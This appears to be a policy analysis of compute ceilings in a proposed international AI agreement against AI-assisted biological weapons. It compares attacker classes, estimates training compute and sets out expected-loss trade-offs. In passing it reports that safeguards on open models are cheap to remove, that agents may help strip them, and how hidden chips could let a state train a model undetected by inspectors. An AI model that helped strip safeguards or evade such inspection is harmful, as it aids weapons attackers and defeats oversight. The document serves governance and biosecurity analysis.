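Reinforcement learning is making pre-training compute a poor guide to what a model can do. In this later phase of training, the model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well it did. Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks to generate over 100 million attempts, and reports that its model, Beam, kept improving with no sign of a plateau.

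Reflection doesn't give the total compute for reinforcement learning, but two rough calculations are possible. If the average attempt was 50,000 tokens long, generating the attempts and training on them took about 10^24 FLOP. If each chip averaged a tenth of the top speed of an H100, an older and slower chip, the total was about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning therefore added between a quarter and one and a half times the compute of pre-training. The higher estimate raises Beam's total from 3.3 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so two inspectors could disagree in good faith about whether it exceeded a ceiling of 5 × 10^24.

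A ceiling should count all training phases together, because otherwise developers would move compute from the limited phase to the unlimited one. It also has to cover later training of finished models. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for such training, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

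Training compute, however defined, excludes the compute people use to run a model. On one multi-step biology task carried out on a computer, Beam's average score was 27.9%, but the best of three attempts at each problem averaged 51.6%. Someone who can recognise a good answer could get the higher score from the same model by running more attempts. This favours experts, since a novice may not know which attempt to trust. The training compute at which a model substantially helps experts could therefore fall faster than the figure for novices.

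Software tools have a similar effect. Agents can operate specialised biological models, including openly available ones, and GovAI warns that agents may also help people remove the safeguards from these models. A general model below the ceiling, combined with a biological model too small for any ceiling to cover, might do what neither could alone. The criterion would have to test the two models together, and a single compute figure could not represent the combination.

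Developers also differ greatly in efficiency at any one time. On Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 took about eight times as much compute as the upper limit for GPT-5, which came out a month later and was about as capable. That difference would use up most of a tenfold margin before any further progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, every mid-2025 figure in the table of ceilings would fall to less than a quarter of its current value, and a ceiling with a tenfold margin would be out of date within a year.

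## Choosing the criterion and checking whom the ceiling would stop

Even a well-placed ceiling only denies attackers the help of models that nobody has trained yet. Before choosing a criterion, a negotiator should ask where each class of attacker would get its model and whether the ceiling would change that.

### Novices depend on what others have released

Novices are very unlikely to train a large model themselves, because a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars and takes skills that few people have. Instead, they use models that companies have already built. A ceiling can cut off the supply of new models, but novices could still use the existing ones.

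Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under their draft agreement, people could keep using all of these models. Scher and colleagues see no alternative for the openly published ones, because nobody can recall the copies.

Safeguards also matter least on open models. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open models and found their capabilities close to those of frontier models. She says removing their safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial".

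The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models would allow a model the size of Reflection's Beam to be trained on about 700 billion more tokens, using 3% of the compute of Beam's pre-training. The limit could stop someone from turning an old model into a much more capable one, but it would not stop anyone from removing safeguards. Retraining Beam on as many as a billion tokens would take only 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a seventieth of the level at which monitoring begins. Because the limit applies to each run separately, negotiators would also want to add that successive runs on the same model count together.

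How much a novice ceiling can achieve therefore depends on whether open models already meet the novice criterion. If benchmark scores count as evidence, at least 13 open models meet it, and a ceiling would come too late to keep their help from novices. If developers' findings count, GPT-5 meets the criterion but the open gpt-oss-120b does not, so a ceiling could stop open models from meeting it. If only completed laboratory work counts, no model is known to meet the criterion, and a ceiling could still prevent all the help that matters. Benchmark scores give the lowest ceiling, but if they are the right evidence, a ceiling would also do the least about novices.

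Even then, a low ceiling would still have some use, since later models would presumably help novices more than existing ones do. Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, there is still a lot that a ceiling could prevent.

Better training methods would gradually undo that protection. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used so far, a developer could in five years match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, using only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish that training run in three days, and the draft would not require anyone to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

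For this reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods and limits monitored runs to an approved list of techniques. A government that worries only about weapons may think a ban on AI research goes too far. Without the ban, it would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and enforcement would get harder each time.

### Skilled actors can also use specialised biological models

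A trained biologist can use the same open models as a novice, as well as specialised models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The specialised models can be useful with far less training compute, because all of their training goes into biology. A novice would get little from one, since it takes expertise to pose a sensible question and interpret the result.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* points out that this gave biological models more oversight than general-purpose ones. According to Fortune (2025), the reporting requirement for powerful models was one major part of the order that remained in effect until President Trump revoked it.

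No other US compute threshold for biological models appears to have replaced it. A May 2025 executive order directed the White House science office to revise its policies on risky research and on screening orders for synthetic genetic material. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done either, according to Legis1 (2026). The July 2025 AI Action Plan would make screening a condition of federal research funding, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Screening is another barrier for an attacker, but it does not affect who can train a biological model. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports talks between the White House and AI companies about voluntary standards for new models, and bills in Congress that would require tests before release.

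A compute ceiling for general models would leave a gap for biological models. Under MIRI's draft, a biological model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and one trained with up to 10^24 FLOP could go ahead if inspectors agreed. A larger one might qualify for the medical technology exemption. That exemption has obvious benefits, but a model that designs better medicines may also be one that a skilled attacker wants.

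Negotiators could revive the separate threshold for biological models. They would have to define "primarily", or a developer could escape the rule by adding enough ordinary text to the training data. They would also need evidence for the figure of 10^23 operations, which has no known link to what a trained person can do with such a model.

Other controls may suit these models better than a compute ceiling. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes companies that offer biological design through a web interface, which gives customers the capability without giving them the model. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) recommended a framework for controlling biological data. Data controls could work where a compute ceiling fails, because a small model still needs the right data. RAND's Risk Index Observatory, listed in its *Terrorism Risk Management*, directly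 assesses the misuse capabilities of AI biological tools. None of these measures would recall a biological model that is already public.

### States can train, get an exemption or cheat

A state can train its own model instead of waiting for someone to release one. If it stays outside the agreement, the ceiling won't apply to it, though members would refuse to sell it AI chips. If it joins, it can seek an exemption or break the rules in secret.

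The exemption rules would matter a good deal. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body decides which activities are safe, and the United States and China can each veto the decision. *Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, instead requires a two-thirds vote of the agreement's council. It also treats a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as approved if the inspection agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days. A government with a questionable project would much prefer this default to a rule requiring written approval.

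Sensitive sites are another weak point. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to them and rely more on automated checks, because militaries and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to take part. Weaker inspection is probably necessary to reach an agreement, but a secret weapons programme would be more likely to use a military site than a commercial data centre.

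How easily a state could cheat depends on how much compute it needs. The next table uses the chip speed from Scher and colleagues' example and their judgements of how hard hidden chips would be to find. The last column is for 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the level in today's terms at which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 still fell short of the expert criterion for novel agents.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
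|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months | Nearly 13 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 15 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About a day | 6–7 weeks |

Inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching a cheating state only if training a model to give the help it wants takes a lot of compute. Many governments could afford a thousand H100s, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025, roughly as much as South Africa's whole biological weapons programme. If training a model that can help with novel agents takes more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the state would have to hide its chips for well over a year or risk using a facility that other countries could find. If 10^24 FLOP is enough, it could finish before anyone had much chance to notice.

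Scher and colleagues name secret state projects as one way their agreement could fail. A state might also avoid training a model by stealing one that another country trained before the agreement.

### The largest source of harm may not be the easiest to stop

The attackers' sources of models suggest what a ceiling could do about each class.

| Attacker | Where the model would come from | What a ceiling changes |
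|---|---|---|
| Novice | Open models and commercial services | Prevents better ones, leaves existing ones |
| Skilled lone actor | The same, plus biological models | The same, but may miss biological models |
| Organised group | The same, or possibly a secret training run | The same, and makes a secret run riskier |
| State programme | Its own training, an exemption or theft | Adds delay and a risk of exposure |

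A group with Aum Shinrikyo's $60 million could have bought the chips for a secret training run, but it would also have needed experienced AI engineers and somewhere to hide the facility. Most organised groups would probably find it easier to use open models.

Guerra and colleagues make a similar distinction in a strategy published in August (RAND, 2026), which proposes nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. Lone individuals with few resources may fail if they can't get materials and information, whereas well-funded groups and states are harder to stop and may respond more to the cost of an attack or the risk of being caught. According to the summary reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, states "might be immune to access controls".

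ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (October 2026) reports that RAND sorts attackers into six profiles and finds a trade-off between disrupting and deterring them. Some, such as ideologically driven groups, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Threats of retaliation are unlikely to stop these groups, so a ceiling may be more useful against them than against states.

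The measures RAND's announcement describes do not include a compute ceiling, so applying the distinction to a ceiling is an inference, though a natural one, because a ceiling works by denying people access to something. But RAND considers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, so its profiles may fit less well for the much smaller epidemics in Righetti's estimates.

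For novel agents, state programmes may be both the largest source of added harm and the hardest group for a ceiling to stop. For known agents, novices probably add the most harm, and a ceiling could stop many of them if it took effect before the release of an open model that gave them enough help.

### The case for each option

The best argument for a novice ceiling is that it targets people who depend entirely on other people's models and who probably account for most of the added harm from known agents. Researchers can also test novice uplift with ordinary volunteers and harmless tasks. The ceiling's main weakness is that trained people may benefit from models too weak to help novices.

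An expert ceiling for novel agents would target weapons that could kill far more people. No developer has declared that an existing model meets this criterion, so a ceiling would not come too late. It would also probably be high enough to permit many useful models and make violations easier to detect. But it would do little about novices if they need less capable models, and it would depend on finding out what states are doing. An expert ceiling for known agents could be lower than a novice ceiling, and it would restrict many models that ordinary scientists use.

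A cautious government could take the lower of the two estimates. It would then not need to know whether novices or experts benefit first, which is a considerable advantage because few trials exist. But the lower of two uncertain estimates tends to be too low. Suppose the right ceiling under both criteria is 10^24 FLOP, and each estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, independently of the other. The lower estimate would be three times too low in three cases out of four. Adding more criteria makes the problem worse, so a government that takes the lowest of several estimates should not also apply a large safety margin to each one.

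Tiers like those in MIRI's draft, which allow supervised training between a lower and a higher threshold, would avoid relying on a single number for every purpose. On the illustrative figures from the conversion, supervision might begin near 10^23 FLOP and prohibition near 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Benchmark scores and the thin evidence on experts with known agents both support the lower figure, and the higher one follows from developers' precautionary findings on novices.

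Under the draft, inspectors could request copies of a model during and after training, and the technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. In a weapons agreement, testers would give the model to novices and trained people before its release. Governments would learn where the dangerous level is instead of guessing from older models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also recommends using such evaluations to recalibrate a compute threshold over time. It rejects them as the main trigger for a pause, arguing that tests can't cover every risk from an advanced model. This objection is weaker for a weapons ceiling, which concerns a risk specific enough to test.

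Tiers also have drawbacks. A supervised model has already been trained, so someone could steal it. A wet-lab trial can take more than a year, so testers would have to start with quick tests and run laboratory trials only on models whose results are uncertain. Even so, tiers look like the best of the four options while nobody knows whether novices or trained people need the more capable model. This holds only if developers cannot publish a supervised model before the tests end.

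### A worked comparison of losses

Any of these options can put the ceiling too high or too low. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. That argument is persuasive if the cliff is human extinction. The expected harm from weapons is large but finite, so the benefits of more capable models could outweigh it, and a negotiator has to compare the two.

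Suppose the choice is between a lower and a higher ceiling. The higher one may turn out to be too high, because it permits models that substantially help attackers. The lower one gives up the benefits of the models between the two ceilings, whether or not they are dangerous, and prevents only part of the harm, because some attackers will use older models or cheat. The yearly losses are:

expected loss with the higher ceiling = chance it is too high × harm if so

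expected loss with the lower ceiling = benefit forgone + the same expected harm × share the ceiling fails to prevent

All the inputs below are invented except the harm from novices. That figure is roughly the 24,000 added deaths a year from Righetti's point estimates, multiplied by his value per death.

| | Novices, known agents | States, novel agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the higher ceiling is too high | 30% | 5% |
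| Harm a year if so | $200 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Share the lower ceiling prevents | 80% | 10% |
| Benefit forgone a year | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss, higher ceiling | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss, lower ceiling | $32 billion | $110 billion |

States are the larger danger in this example, but the lower ceiling is worth imposing only to stop novices. It would prevent $48 billion of the expected harm from novices and only $10 billion of the expected harm from states.

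The choice for novices would flip if any one of the following were true:

- the chance that the higher ceiling is too high was below 12.5%;
- the harm was below $83 billion a year, or about 10,000 deaths;
- the lower ceiling prevented less than a third of the harm;
- the benefit forgone was above $48 billion a year.

Each of these is a change by a factor of 2.4, so the least certain input matters most. Righetti's intervals are wide enough that the harm could change which ceiling is better, in either direction. The share of the harm that a lower ceiling would prevent is also very uncertain, but a government can learn more about it before signing by testing open models. If those models already give novices most of the help, so that a lower ceiling would prevent only 10% of the harm, the lower ceiling's expected loss rises to $74 billion and the higher ceiling becomes the better choice.

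The yearly comparison leaves out that governments can raise a ceiling that was too low but can't recall a dangerous model after its release. Suppose supervised tests would show within two years whether the models between the two ceilings are dangerous. If the models are harmless, governments raise the lower ceiling and lose two years of benefits. If they are dangerous, governments keep the lower ceiling for ten years.

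Over those ten years, the lower ceiling would mean losing an average of $88 billion in benefits, less than half the $200 billion lost if it were permanent. Since the higher ceiling would allow $600 billion in expected harm, the lower one would be worthwhile if it prevented just 15% of the harm from novices, instead of a third. This is a strong argument for tiers, because under a plain prohibition nobody could train the models needed for the tests.

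### Errors to look for when reviewing a ceiling

A reviewer should check the case for a ceiling, or for raising one, for these errors:

- The attacker and the weapon change together. If the argument compares novices who want known agents with experts who want novel ones, ask for results on trained people with known agents.
- Someone mistakes the level of risk for its increase. The fact that trained people carried out most serious past attacks is about existing risk. Ask how much the model raises each class's chance of success.
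- Someone treats a null trial as proof of safety. Check that the interval around the result excludes the help that the criterion prohibits, and that the model had no refusals or filters.
- The standard of evidence differs between classes. Ask for the same kind of evidence on novices and experts.
- The estimate of benefits ignores existing models. Ask how much of the help attackers could already get from open models, including biological ones.
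- The developer rewords the criterion after a model reaches it. The change may be a real clarification, as Anthropic says of its June 2026 revision, but the developer should report the model's result under both wordings. An agreement could also require that a new wording apply only to models whose training starts after the change.
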